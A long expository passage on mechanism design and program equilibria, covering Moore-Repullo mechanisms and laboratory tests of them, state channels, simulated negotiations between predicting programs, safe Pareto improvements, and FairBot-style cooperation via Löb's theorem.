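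The test offer after "low" exposes a liar because its price is between the two possible values. A liar pays 25 plus the fine, and an honest buyer of a high-quality good pays 35, so in theory any fine above 10 makes lying more expensive than honesty.

It also matters that the players move in turn. Suppose the buyer says "low" about a good worth 70 and announces that he will refuse any test offer. A seller who believes him won't challenge, so the buyer pays 10 and never has to act on the threat. This is a Nash equilibrium, but Moore and Repullo exclude it by requiring subgame perfection. Under that requirement, the players' strategies must form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Refusing the test offer would lose the buyer 45, so if he is self-interested he would not carry out the threat.

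A single-step procedure is weaker. The contract could require both parties to state the quality simultaneously and penalize both if their answers differ. Telling the truth would then be an equilibrium, but so would both parties reporting the same false quality.

### Small doubts about quality

The argument assumes that both parties know the quality, that each knows the other knows, and so on. Suppose instead that each gets a private signal that is right 99% of the time. A buyer sees a low signal and truthfully says "low", and the seller challenges him. If he believes that everyone is playing honestly, he infers that the seller saw a high signal. Because the two signals are equally reliable, he now thinks the good is equally likely to be worth 70 or 20. Its expected value is 45, so he accepts the test offer at 25. But then the seller should challenge honest buyers even when her own signal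 is low, because she will collect 50 instead of 10. Better signals would not help, because they make conflicts rarer but don't change what the buyer should conclude when one occurs.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) shows that truth-telling also fails if the buyer is much better informed than the seller. If buyers were honest, the seller would trust the buyer's announcement over her own signal and let "low" stand even after seeing a high signal. A buyer who expected this would always say "low".

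They also describe an equilibrium in which the seller never challenges. In their example, the good is worth 14 or 10, the buyer is supposed to pay its full value, each fine is 9, and the test offer after a report of "low" is a price of 6. A buyer who refuses the offer has an even chance of getting the good. The mechanism works with shared knowledge, because a buyer who has lied about a good worth 14 prefers a gain of 8 to an even chance of 14 and accepts, while an honest buyer of a good worth 10 prefers an even chance of 10 to a gain of 4 and refuses.

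If there is also a tiny chance of error, and the low signal is usually right when the two signals conflict, the buyer can say "low" whatever he sees. He plans to refuse any test offer, because he would assume that an unexpected challenge was a mistake by a seller who had seen a low signal. The seller expects him to refuse. If she challenged, she would have an even chance of keeping the good but pay a fine of 9, for a payoff of −2 at best. She earns 10 by staying quiet, so she doesn't challenge, and the buyer pays 10 for a good worth 14, however small the chance of error.

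Aghion and colleagues prove a general theorem about mechanisms that are played in stages, with finitely many states and moves, and whose outcome rule is not "Maskin monotonic". For any such mechanism, an arbitrarily small doubt can create a bad equilibrium, though people might not play it. A monotonic rule keeps choosing an outcome as long as that outcome does not fall in anyone's ranking. When the good's value to the buyer rises from 20 to 70, buying it for 10 falls in nobody's ranking, so a monotonic rule that set the price at 10 would keep it there. Any contract that pays more for better quality is therefore not monotonic.

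*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that these results allow for too many kinds of doubt, since each party typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does. The objection is fair against the equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low", because there the seller's low signal outweighs whatever the buyer saw. But the original mechanism still fails when the buyer is better informed and the seller defers to him.

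### What buyers did in the laboratory

Aghion and colleagues tested the version with values of 70 and 20 on 348 students at the University of Melbourne in 2009. Each buyer received either a container worth 70, which held twenty red balls, or one worth 20, which held twenty blue balls. The seller and the buyer each saw one ball drawn from the buyer's container, so both knew its value. In other rounds, one or two balls in each container had the wrong colour, which made the signals 95% or 90% reliable. Everyone played ten rounds with perfect signals and ten with imperfect ones, changing partners every round.

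With perfect signals, the later steps went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and 4.1% of truthful announcements of "high". Buyers accepted more than 90% of test offers after lying and refused nearly all of them after telling the truth. Yet buyers with a valuable container lied 30.8% of the time, and still lied about a quarter of the time in the last four rounds.

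A follow-up with 90 more people suggests why. The researchers paid buyers for accurate forecasts of what sellers would do. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge 30.4% of truthful announcements and 58.7% of lies, whereas sellers actually challenged 9.1% and 85.0%. Under the buyers' average forecasts, telling the truth was worth 0.696 × 35 − 0.304 × 25, or about 17, and lying was worth 0.413 × 60 + 0.587 × 20, or about 37. At the sellers' actual rates, telling the truth was worth about 29.5 and lying 26. The buyers' forecasts were wrong, but a few erratic sellers had still removed most of honesty's theoretical advantage.

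In 73% of the cases where buyers told the truth, their own forecasts implied that lying would have paid more. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore came from a dislike of lying rather than from the mechanism.

The mistaken beliefs were also hard to correct, because people who never trigger a part of a mechanism get no evidence about how it would work. A buyer who always lies, for example, never finds out how sellers respond to the truth. In the follow-up, about 27% of buyers lied in all of the last ten rounds and in almost every round before that. These buyers told 64% of all the lies.

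To test whether fear of false challenges caused the lying, the researchers ran sessions in which sellers could not challenge an announcement of "high". Among players with ten rounds of practice, lying fell to 7.1% when signals were perfect but remained at 27.0% when signals were 90% reliable, so doubts about quality also caused some of the lying.

With the original rules, buyers with a high signal lied 45.9% of the time when signals were 95% reliable and 52.2% when they were 90% reliable. In extra sessions with 99% reliable signals, they lied about as often as at 95%. Sellers with a low signal challenged buyers who reported "low" in 4.8% of cases when signals were perfect and in about 20% when they were imperfect. Buyers who had also seen a low signal accepted 2.4% of the resulting test offers when signals were perfect and nearly 30% when they were imperfect. One would expect this pattern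 if a challenge makes people doubt their own signal.

Eric Maskin, the economist after whom the monotonicity condition is named, suggested to the researchers that people who write their own contract would discuss how to play it, and so might worry less about each other's mistakes. The students had no such discussion, so the experiment did not test whether it would have helped.

### Retaliation against justified challenges

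The Melbourne experiment deliberately made spite expensive. A buyer who lied and then refused the test offer gave up 45 to take 75 from the seller. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) reports what happened when spite was cheap.

In their experiment, the seller first chose how hard to work. High effort cost her 120 and made the good worth 260 to the buyer, a joint gain of 140. Low effort cost her 30 and made it worth 120, a joint gain of 90. But without a mechanism, the buyer could claim that the good was worth very little and pay accordingly, which economists call the hold-up problem. Under the mechanism, the buyer announced a value between 100 and 300, and the price rose with the announcement. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and received a test offer at 5 above the value he had named. If he refused the offer, the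 seller also paid 250.

Suppose the good is worth 260 to the buyer, but he says 240 and so pays 175 instead of 190. If the seller challenges, he is fined 250 and can buy at 245. Refusing to buy costs him 15 and costs the seller 745, because she loses the price of 245 and the buyer's fine of 250, and has to pay 250 herself. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, calculate that a buyer will refuse if he is willing to give up just two cents to take a dollar from someone who has had him fined.

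Buyers refused about 80% of test offers. Sellers expected this, and after high effort they challenged an announcement of 240 only 18% of the time. Buyers in turn expected small lies to go unchallenged, and after high effort they told such lies in 54% of cases. Sellers chose high effort in only 57% of rounds. When the players could later opt out of the mechanism, most pairs did.

Confusion is a poor explanation for the refusals, because confused buyers would also have accepted offers that they should have refused. The players had filled in a questionnaire about revenge and reciprocity two weeks earlier, and the buyers most inclined to retaliate told more small lies. In effect, these buyers were playing the equilibrium that subgame perfection excludes. Their threat to refuse the test offer deterred most sellers from challenging their lies, and when a seller did challenge one, the buyer usually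 carried out the threat.

Fehr and colleagues tried two simple repairs. The first lowered every price by 20 so that an honest buyer had more to lose from a challenge. Small lies fell sharply, to about 16% of cases, but buyers still refused most test offers. Some also overstated the value because they feared that sellers would challenge a truthful report. In the first five rounds, the average pair jointly lost 7.9, although they could have gained 90 without any mechanism.

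The second repair kept the lower prices and cut the fine from 250 to 80. After high effort, 41% of buyers now announced 100, the lowest value allowed. They expected a challenge, paid the fine, bought the good for 105 and were left with a certain profit of 75. An honest buyer could earn 90, but would lose 80 if the seller challenged him and he refused the offer. When pairs could choose whether to keep the mechanism, only about 36% did so in either version.

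In their more successful redesign, the buyer and seller announce the value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at the corresponding price. If they disagree, the seller pays her fine at once, which gives her a grievance of her own, and then decides whether to challenge. If she challenges, the buyer pays his fine and receives a test offer, as before, but she does not pay a second fine if he refuses it.

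This changes her calculation when the buyer says 240 and is sure to refuse the test offer. Under the old rules, challenging him took her from 175 to −250, a loss of 425, and cost him 335. She would challenge only if she were willing to give up $1.27 to take a dollar from him, and few people are that vengeful. With the same fines under the new rules, she pays her own fine whether or not she challenges, so a failed challenge costs her only 175 more. She now has to give up just 52 cents for each dollar she takes from him, and she has just paid a fine because of his lie. A buyer who expects her to be angry enough to challenge will tell the truth.

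Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) report in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that the new mechanism achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. However, if both parties expect an announcement of 240 for a good worth 260, a seller who announces the true value instead pays a fine and then faces a buyer who may refuse the test offer. She may prefer to go along with the lie, which costs her only 15. Fehr and colleagues prove that for some combinations of tempers, this shared lie is an equilibrium under the new rules, although the old rules would have produced the truth.

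### Mechanisms that matter because someone refuses them

A mechanism can also go unused because someone rejects it at the start. In *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* (2011), Gorkem Celik and Michael Peters study players who will play an ordinary game unless they all accept a mechanism in its place. They show by example that a designer who considers only mechanisms everyone will accept can miss some achievable outcomes, because a refusal can reveal private information and so change how the ordinary game is played.

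Suppose Alice's firm and Bob's firm will compete unless both sign an agreement. Each decides without seeing the other's answer, and both answers then become public. Only Alice knows whether her costs are high or low. Bob would make $5 million from competition if he knew nothing about her costs, but only $2 million if they were revealed beforehand, whether high or low, because she would then compete harder.

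An agreement that gives Bob $3 million fails if Alice would sign it whatever her costs, because he would learn nothing from her signature and could refuse and expect $5 million. If the terms suit Alice only when her costs are low, she signs only then, so her answer reveals whether they are low or high. Bob can then no longer make $5 million by refusing. He signs because signing gets him $3 million instead of $2 million if her costs are low, and if they are high, they compete and he gets $2 million whatever he answered.

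Alice refuses the agreement whenever her costs are high, so it goes unused. Bob accepts it when her costs are low, but only because she would have refused it if they were high. A merely imagined agreement would not work, because Bob learns her costs from the answer she actually gives.

### State channels and the need to keep watch

Some of the purest examples of unused arbitration are on blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain together. Recording a payment there takes time and usually requires a fee, so two people who expect to pay each other many times can open a state channel instead. For example, Alice and Bob each deposit $100 with a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. They then send each other signed messages stating the latest balance. When they finish, they report the final balance to the contract, which pays each of them their share.

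Suppose Bob owned $150 of the $200 last week and owns $60 today. He might submit last week's message to claim $150. The contract gives Alice a fixed period to respond with a later message signed by Bob, and if she does, it pays out according to that message. In the Lightning Network, which handles bitcoin payments this way, a person who catches the other submitting an old balance can take everything in the channel. Alice and Bob can therefore treat each message almost as if the blockchain had recorded it. They can even agree on further contracts without posting them, because either could post them in a dispute.

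A state channel avoids the main weakness of the Moore-Repullo mechanism. A signature is proof, so the contract needs no test offer, and Alice doesn't have to guess whether Bob would spite her by refusing one. But the contract can act only on messages that someone submits, so if Alice is offline for the whole period, Bob keeps the money.

The number of penalties on the blockchain is a poor guide to how often people cheat. An old balance that nobody challenges looks to outsiders like an ordinary closure, so few penalties could mean that few people cheat or that few people watch for cheating.

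Incentives to watch also weaken when nobody cheats. Suppose watching costs c and catching a cheat brings a reward R. A cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses a deposit D if somebody does. If cheating never happened, watching would be a waste of money, and if nobody watched, cheating would pay. In equilibrium both happen some of the time:

probability of cheating = c/R

probability of watching = G/(G + D)

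Suppose watching costs $1, catching a cheat earns $100, cheating undetected earns $50, and a caught cheat loses a $450 deposit. People then cheat 1% of the time and watch 10% of the time. Raising the deposit to $950 without changing the reward halves how often people watch but does not reduce cheating.

Computer scientists call a version of this problem the verifier's dilemma. It is sharper in optimistic rollups, where an operator posts the result of a large batch of transactions and the result stands unless someone disputes it within a set period, often about a week. Anyone may check the operator's work, so each person may leave the job to the others. Designers can pay people for watching as well as for catching cheats, or ask them at random for an answer that only someone who had done the check could give. In a channel between two people, the person at risk has a reason to watch because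 her own money is at stake, and a service called a watchtower can watch for her while she is offline. Since software does the watching, c is small, and by the first formula a small c also makes cheating rare.

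## Acting as if a mechanism existed

A state channel rarely needs its smart contract to settle a dispute, but the contract has to exist. In January 2024, StrivingForLegibility proposed doing without the contract. The proposal takes up the last three posts of *Delegative Decision Theory*, a series about what kinds of software people should trust to make decisions for them. Two programs that can predict each other can each work out what a vote, an auction or a negotiation between them would have produced, then act on the result as if the mechanism had run.

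Suppose three delivery robots from different companies have to pick a radio channel. Two do slightly better on channel A and one on channel B, but all three do much better on a shared channel than alone. If each robot has this information, each can work out that A would win a majority vote and tune to A. None of them gains by choosing another channel, because it would be alone there.

Acting as if an auction had happened can require a real payment. Say two robots need the same charging point, and both know that a charge is worth $5 to the first and $3 to the second. In a second-price auction the first robot would win and pay $3, which in this case goes to the loser. To act as if the auction had happened, the second robot must stay away and the first must actually send it $3. Economists use second-price auctions to get honest bids, but these robots already know each other's values. The imagined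 auction is useful here because it settles who charges and how much money changes hands. It doesn't make the first robot pay, though. Once that robot has charged, it would be $3 better off keeping the money, so the second robot needs some assurance beforehand that it will be paid.

### Commitments as sets of policies

StrivingForLegibility describes such assurances in terms of sets. Let Π be the set of all policies an agent could carry out. A commitment is a subset Φ of Π such that others can tell the agent will carry out a policy in Φ. If Φ is all of Π, the commitment rules nothing out. If Φ contains a single policy, the others know exactly what the agent will do. A general who burns the bridge behind his army makes a commitment between these extremes, since he can no longer retreat but can still choose how to fight.

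Economists had already studied commitments of this kind. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, analysed games in which players first restrict themselves to some of their strategies and then play the remaining game. These restrictions don't help in a Prisoners' Dilemma played once. If Alice gives up the option of keeping her money, Bob keeps his and she loses $100. Renou showed that the power to commit can lead to efficient outcomes when the players repeat the dilemma a fixed number of times. In a repeated game, a player's strategy can respond to what the other player did in earlier rounds.

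A conditional commitment applies only if a stated condition holds, so it brings some of this responsiveness to a game played once. For example, Alice might commit to pay in if she can establish that Bob will, and to keep her money otherwise. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved that, in two-person games, conditional commitments can support essentially any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone.

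A joint commitment is a restriction on combinations of policies. It can rule out things that separate commitments can't. A traffic light in Chicken, for instance, amounts to the joint commitment

Φ = {(straight, swerve), (swerve, straight)}

Alice and Bob may each still take either action, but together they have ruled out the crash and the case where both hold back. They still need a way to tell which of the two remaining combinations to carry out.

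### A shared signal in Chicken

Without a signal, Chicken has only one equilibrium that treats Alice and Bob alike, in which each goes straight with probability 2/3. If Bob does so, Alice gets 2/3 on average whether she goes straight (1/3 × 2) or swerves (2/3 × 1), so she can't gain by changing her strategy. The same is true for Bob.

With a light that favours each of them half the time, each earns 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5.

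Game theorists call a self-enforcing signal of this kind a correlated equilibrium. Let P(a, b) be the probability that the signal tells Alice to do a and Bob to do b. The signal is a correlated equilibrium if, for every action a that it might recommend to Alice and every alternative a′,

Σ P(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

where u is Alice's payoff and the sum runs over Bob's actions b, and if the same holds for Bob. In other words, someone who hears only her own instruction, and expects the other to obey his, never gains by disobeying. The light in Chicken passes this test.

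The agents can imagine the light, but they need a real event to drive it, one that both can observe and neither can predict or control. A coin that nobody tossed has no result for them to work out, and two programs that each simulate a toss may get different answers. Two drivers who meet by chance can use the minute on a dashboard clock, though a driver who knew the rule could time her arrival to get a green light.

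Agents who can exchange messages can make their own signal. Each chooses 0 or 1 and sends it in encrypted form, so that the other can't read it yet and the sender can't change it. Then both reveal their numbers. Alice goes first if the numbers match, and Bob goes first if they differ. If either chose at random, both results are equally likely whatever the other did. Whoever reveals second might see that they have lost and stop responding, so the agents have to agree that silence counts as losing.

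### Conditional commitments in the Prisoners' Dilemma

A signal to pay in fails the test for a correlated equilibrium, because obeying it costs Alice $100 whatever Bob does. The sum is −$100 times the probability that she receives this signal, so it is negative unless that probability is zero.

A conditional commitment can give Bob a reason to pay in. Suppose Alice's policy is to pay in if Bob has bound himself to the same policy, and to keep her money otherwise. If Bob adopts this policy too, both pay in and he gains $100. If he adopts any other, she keeps her money and he can at best break even. He can no longer get $200 by keeping his money while she pays in, because she pays in only if he has given up that option.

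*Social Choice Theory and Logical Handshakes*, an earlier post in StrivingForLegibility's series, calls this kind of agreement a logical handshake. In that post, an agent's "social choice theory" is its ranking of outcomes by how good they are for everyone together. Each agent checks whether the others share its ranking and will do their part of the top-ranked joint policy. If so, it does its own part; otherwise it does something safer, such as playing its part of a Nash equilibrium.

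The agents must also break ties in the same way. If Alice and Bob rank outcomes in Chicken by total payoff, the two outcomes in which only one of them swerves tie at 3. A shared signal can break the tie.

A handshake can include only some of the players. In a game where three players have two actions each, Alice and Bob may be able to predict each other but not Carol. Alice and Bob can still choose among their four joint actions as if they were one player, so the game becomes one between the pair and Carol. They might use this to benefit everyone or only themselves.

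StrivingForLegibility looked for a formal result that combined shared signals with logical handshakes and did not find one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer later proved such a result in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), for programs that can run one another's code and receive the same random numbers. In equilibrium, these programs can reach any average payoffs that a joint lottery over actions could produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold her down to by choosing their actions independently. That floor is 2/3 in Chicken and $0 in the Prisoners' Dilemma, so the theorem covers payoffs of 1.5 each in Chicken and $100 each in the Prisoners' Dilemma.

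It also covers deals that are much less equal. In Chicken, Bob could go first every time, since Alice would still get 1, more than 2/3. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the programs could use the random numbers so that 60% of the time both players pay, and the other 40% only Bob does. Alice would then gain $140 on average and Bob $20. Conditional commitments can enforce any of these deals, so the agents still have to choose one, which they can do by imagining a negotiation.

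### Simulating a negotiation

*To Boldly Code* illustrates the procedure with a story. Alice and Bob write programs, AliceBot and BobBot, to play a game G for them, and each program has the other's code. In G, as in the Prisoners' Dilemma, each player's own incentives lead to a result that is worse for both. Alice designs a second game, N(G), in which the players negotiate over how to play G. Nobody plays N(G), but the programs work out how it would go.

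1. AliceBot simulates a copy of itself and a copy of BobBot and gives both copies the relevant facts about G. These copies are the negotiators. The original programs, which will act in G, are the implementers.
2. AliceBot's negotiator proposes to discuss a set of joint policies and lists the conditions that AliceBot's implementer will check before doing its part.
3. BobBot's negotiator replies with its own conditions. It requires that AliceBot has given it all the material facts, that AliceBot's implementer will do its part, and that the deal is fair by Bob's standard.
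4. The negotiation either produces a conditional joint commitment Φ or ends without one.
5. Each implementer checks the conditions. If they hold, it carries out its part of a joint policy in Φ. If they don't, it falls back on what it would have done without an agreement.

If G is the Prisoners' Dilemma, Φ could contain just one joint policy, in which both pay in $100, provided each implementer can confirm that the other will. Both confirm this and pay. The negotiation determines what they do, although neither program sends the other a message.

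In the story, Bob had thought of a different mechanism, so BobBot starts by simulating that one. The simulated copy of AliceBot detects that the real AliceBot would ignore the result, so it returns an error message. BobBot then analyses AliceBot's code, finds that its behaviour depends on N(G), and takes part in that negotiation. This works because Bob gave his program a fallback. If each program had accepted only its own mechanism, they would not have reached an agreement. Alice and Bob also have slightly different ideas of fairness, and they lose about 4% of the possible gains because their programs penalise this difference.

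Simulated negotiators could try to extort concessions by making threats. StrivingForLegibility proposes that an implementer should never carry out a deal that is worse for its owner than the disagreement point, whatever the negotiators said. BobBot can read this rule in AliceBot's code and see that it would gain nothing by threatening AliceBot into such a deal. One possible disagreement point is the outcome if the programs couldn't read each other's code. In Chicken, that might be the 2/3 each would get by randomising separately.

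This rule only partly protects Alice. A deal in which she always swerves gives her a payoff of 1, so an implementer that rejects only deals worth less than 2/3 to her would accept it. To get 1.5, she needs a further rule about which improvements on the disagreement point to accept.

Negotiating without messages also makes the calculation harder. Suppose Alice can evaluate a million joint policies and Bob a thousand. If they could talk, they could divide the work and cover 1,001,000. Without communication, each has to reproduce the whole calculation, so they can rely only on what the weaker of the two can handle, which here is a thousand joint policies.

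### Networks of imagined agreements

Even simple games can have far too many joint policies to compare one by one. If two players may each face 20 situations with two possible actions in each, each player has about a million policies, and there are about a trillion joint policies. StrivingForLegibility therefore suggests a network of mechanisms, each of which removes some of the joint policies left by the previous ones. For instance, the players can agree that the best way to deal with each other doesn't involve a war, even if they don't know what the best way is.

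Suppose two countries each decide whether to raid the other and whether to open their markets. A country that raids gains 3, and its victim loses 5. A country that opens its market loses 1, and the other gains 4. Each does better by raiding and keeping its market closed, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both end up with 3 − 5 = −2.

| Joint commitment | Combinations left | Payoff to each country |
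|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | −2 |
| Neither raids | 4 | 0 |
| Neither raids, and both open their markets | 1 | 3 |

The payoff in the middle row assumes that both markets stay closed until there is a trade treaty. The peace treaty leaves trade unsettled but changes what each country gets if trade talks fail. Before peace, Alice would accept a package in which both countries stop raiding and only hers opens its market, because it would leave her with −1 instead of −2. Once she has peace, she can refuse to open her market on those terms and stay at 0.

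This gives Bob a reason to want both issues settled together, since he would then get 4. The countries may therefore disagree about the order of their treaties as well as the terms. StrivingForLegibility recommends dealing with destructive conflict first, partly because trade can make a conflict worse. For example, iron sold to raiders may become weapons for the next raid. If Alice makes peace a prerequisite for trade, the prospect of trade gives Bob another reason to accept peace.

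Peace may also have prerequisites. Two countries might first agree never to use nuclear weapons, so that failed peace talks would be less dangerous. In some bargaining problems, an agent can discourage unfair offers by rejecting them some of the time, but StrivingForLegibility advises against this where a rejection could mean war. A guaranteed but unfair peace may be better than a 96% chance of a fair one and a 4% chance of war, especially if the agent can recover some of the loss in later negotiations.

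A chain of prerequisites is fragile, because one failure blocks everything after it. StrivingForLegibility proposes accepting any one of several agreements at each stage. Similarly, a web browser setting up a secure connection sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one or closes the connection. If Alice requires agreements A and C before she will discuss trade, and each has a 90% chance of success independently of the other, she reaches the trade talks 81% of the time. If she will accept either A or B and either C or D, and all four are independent and equally reliable, she reaches them about 98% of the time. The gain is smaller if the alternatives tend to fail together, for example because they all rely on the same mistaken model of Bob.

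Circular prerequisites block agreement. If Alice won't discuss peace until Bob has settled trade, and Bob won't discuss trade until Alice has settled peace, neither treaty gets started. In a logical handshake, each agent also makes her action depend on the other's, but both conditions can hold at once, and the agents can look for that solution directly. Alice and Bob could avoid this deadlock by putting both treaties into a single joint commitment that takes effect at once, though Alice would then lose the advantage of securing peace first.

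### Replacing a conflict with its simulated result

StrivingForLegibility's agents imagine a successful negotiation, while agents in a more formal line of research imagine a failed one and then improve on the result. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, A would win 60% of the time, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 20. The war is then worth 40 to A and 20 to B on average, while the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Both are better off, and although they have to agree on the odds, neither has to change its view of who deserves the territory.

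DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that do this in general. Such a program first checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If it is, both work out what their default strategies would have produced. Each has a rule that maps every default outcome to one that is at least as good for both players. If the two rules give the same outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

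In one example, two software assistants are scheduling a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. By default, each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite, so there is no meeting and both employers get 0. If both assistants switch to the third slot whenever they would clash, each employer gets 1. Taking turns would give each employer 2 on average, but the assistants would have to settle who goes first.

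Unlike StrivingForLegibility, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove theorems about when agents would choose to do this. One shows that each player will prefer some program that can renegotiate to any that can't, provided that the players favour renegotiation when it doesn't affect their expected payoff and each is certain that the other won't punish her merely for being willing to renegotiate.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes how to get similar gains without simulating anybody. The players actually play a game, but for tokens, and then translate the result into an outcome of the original dispute. In one example, an outcome worth v to a player in part of the original game corresponds to a token outcome worth 0.6v + 2. This rescaling leaves her preferences unchanged, even between gambles, so she has reason to play the token game as she would have played the original. Any outcome worth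 less than 5 improves, so one worth 0 becomes worth 2 and one worth 4 becomes worth 4.4. The players must be able to check afterwards that everyone honoured the translation, but they don't need to read each other's code.

### What the agents must be able to do

StrivingForLegibility's proposal is an informal sketch. The posts define commitments and give an example, but contain no theorems about when a simulated negotiation will succeed or which agreement it will reach. The results by Cooper and colleagues and by DiGiovanni and colleagues cover related but more specific programs.

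The proposal assumes that the agents can model each other accurately. Like Gauthier's constrained maximizers, they must recognise honest partners more than twice as often as they mistake cheats for honest ones, or cheating will be the better strategy in the Prisoners' Dilemma. The models must also cover what the other agent would do in situations that never arise. Programs that simply simulate each other never finish, because each simulation contains another, so their designers need a method that avoids this.

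Commitments must be enforceable as well. Bob can see what a program will do by reading its code, provided that the code he reads is the code that will run. A person or a government has nothing equivalent to show him. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, points out in its research agenda that enforceable commitments can also make conflict worse. Suppose two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until later. Both may commit before either learns of the other's demand, and the two demands add up to 120%.

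A simulated war raises a different problem. An agent who expects no real war has less to lose by demanding too much, so the other side may refuse to take part. The agents could avoid this if each could verify that the other would have made the same demands without the simulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that DiGiovanni and colleagues' results depend on being able to check such counterfactual behaviour precisely, and lists as an open question whether some versions could work without precise checks.

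More complex games require more computing power. StrivingForLegibility notes that if all the agents can predict one another, rank outcomes the same way, can find the best joint policy, and prefer it to no agreement, they can adopt that policy by a logical handshake without imagining any mechanism. Simulated negotiations are meant for cases where the agents can predict one another but meet none of the other conditions, because they can still rule out some bad joint policies. Any agreement they reach must still be better for each agent than the disagreement point.

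## Programs that check each other's conditional promises

Readable code can make a promise such as "I'll pay in if you will" credible, as long as the code that others read is the code that runs. If Bob hands the decision to a program he can't replace later, its code determines what he will do in every case, including cases that never arise, and Alice's program can read that code before it acts.

Game theorists study this arrangement as a program game. The players start from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoners' Dilemma with the two money machines, but each submits a program instead of choosing an action. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(π‖π′) for the action that program π returns after reading program π′. If Alice submits π and Bob submits π′, her payoff is

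U(π, π′) = u(run(π‖π′), run(π′‖π))

where u is her payoff in the ordinary game. Every program must eventually return an action, whatever it reads. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

Letting programs read each other's code adds equilibria without removing the old ones. If Bob's program keeps his money no matter what it reads, Alice can do no better than submit a program that does the same.

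### Matching source code

The simplest conditional program pays in if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps the money. Two economists described it in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz used it in 2004 to introduce program equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The program can compare the two texts because a standard programming trick lets it reconstruct its own.

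CliqueBot always finishes because it only compares two texts. It implements the conditional commitment that Alice pays in only if Bob has committed to the same policy, so a player who submits any other program gets at most $0 instead of $100.

The weakness is that even trivial differences between the programs prevent cooperation. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs defect if one copy has an added comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Alice could give her program a list of other texts to accept, but she would have to work out herself, in advance, which programs belong on it.

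### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A more flexible program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will pay in when it reads FairBot. FairBot pays in if it finds a proof and keeps the money otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never pays in when the other program keeps its money.

When two FairBots meet, both pay in, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect both searches to fail, since each program seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

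Löb's theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let □p mean "the system has a proof of p". If the system can prove □p → p ("if p has a proof, then p is true"), it can also prove p. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If p is a contradiction, □p → p amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proved its own consistency would also prove a contradiction.

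Now let A be "Alice's FairBot pays in when it reads Bob's" and B be "Bob's FairBot pays in when it reads Alice's". Barasz and colleagues give this argument, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This follows from the code, since each program pays in if there is a proof that the other does.
2. So if □A and □B both hold, A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
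4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed. Line 5 can look like a trick, so it helps to see why Löb's theorem holds. Suppose that the system proves □p → p. Logicians know how to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then p". The argument then runs as follows:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → p), by construction.
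2. If ψ has a proof, then □ψ → p has one too, by line 1.
3. If ψ has a proof, the system can check that proof, so □ψ also has a proof.
4. Putting lines 2 and 3 together, if ψ has a proof, then p has a proof. In symbols, □ψ → □p.
5. Since □p → p by assumption, □ψ → p.
6. By line 1, line 5 is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
7. Since ψ has a proof, the system can prove □ψ, and line 5 then gives p.

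Neither program has to move first. The proof treats the two programs as a whole, without tracing how each would respond to the other's responses.

The result depends on which proof the programs search for. Duclaux and colleagues also consider CupodBot, which pays in unless it finds a proof that the other program will keep its money. By the same argument, with "pay in" and "keep" exchanged, two CupodBots both keep their money.

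A FairBot with no limit on its search might never finish, so Critch studied a version that tries every proof of up to k characters and keeps the money if none works. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on k, such as "two FairBots with limit k both pay in". Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then, if f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Two FairBots therefore cooperate when k is large enough, but with a very small k they find no proof and defect.

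Alice can't gain by replacing her FairBot. If her new program keeps her money when it reads Bob's program, no proof exists that it will pay in, so Bob's program keeps his money too and she gets $0. Critch proved that two differently written programs will also both pay in if each does so whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will, provided that their limits on proof length are large enough and allow for the length of the other's code.

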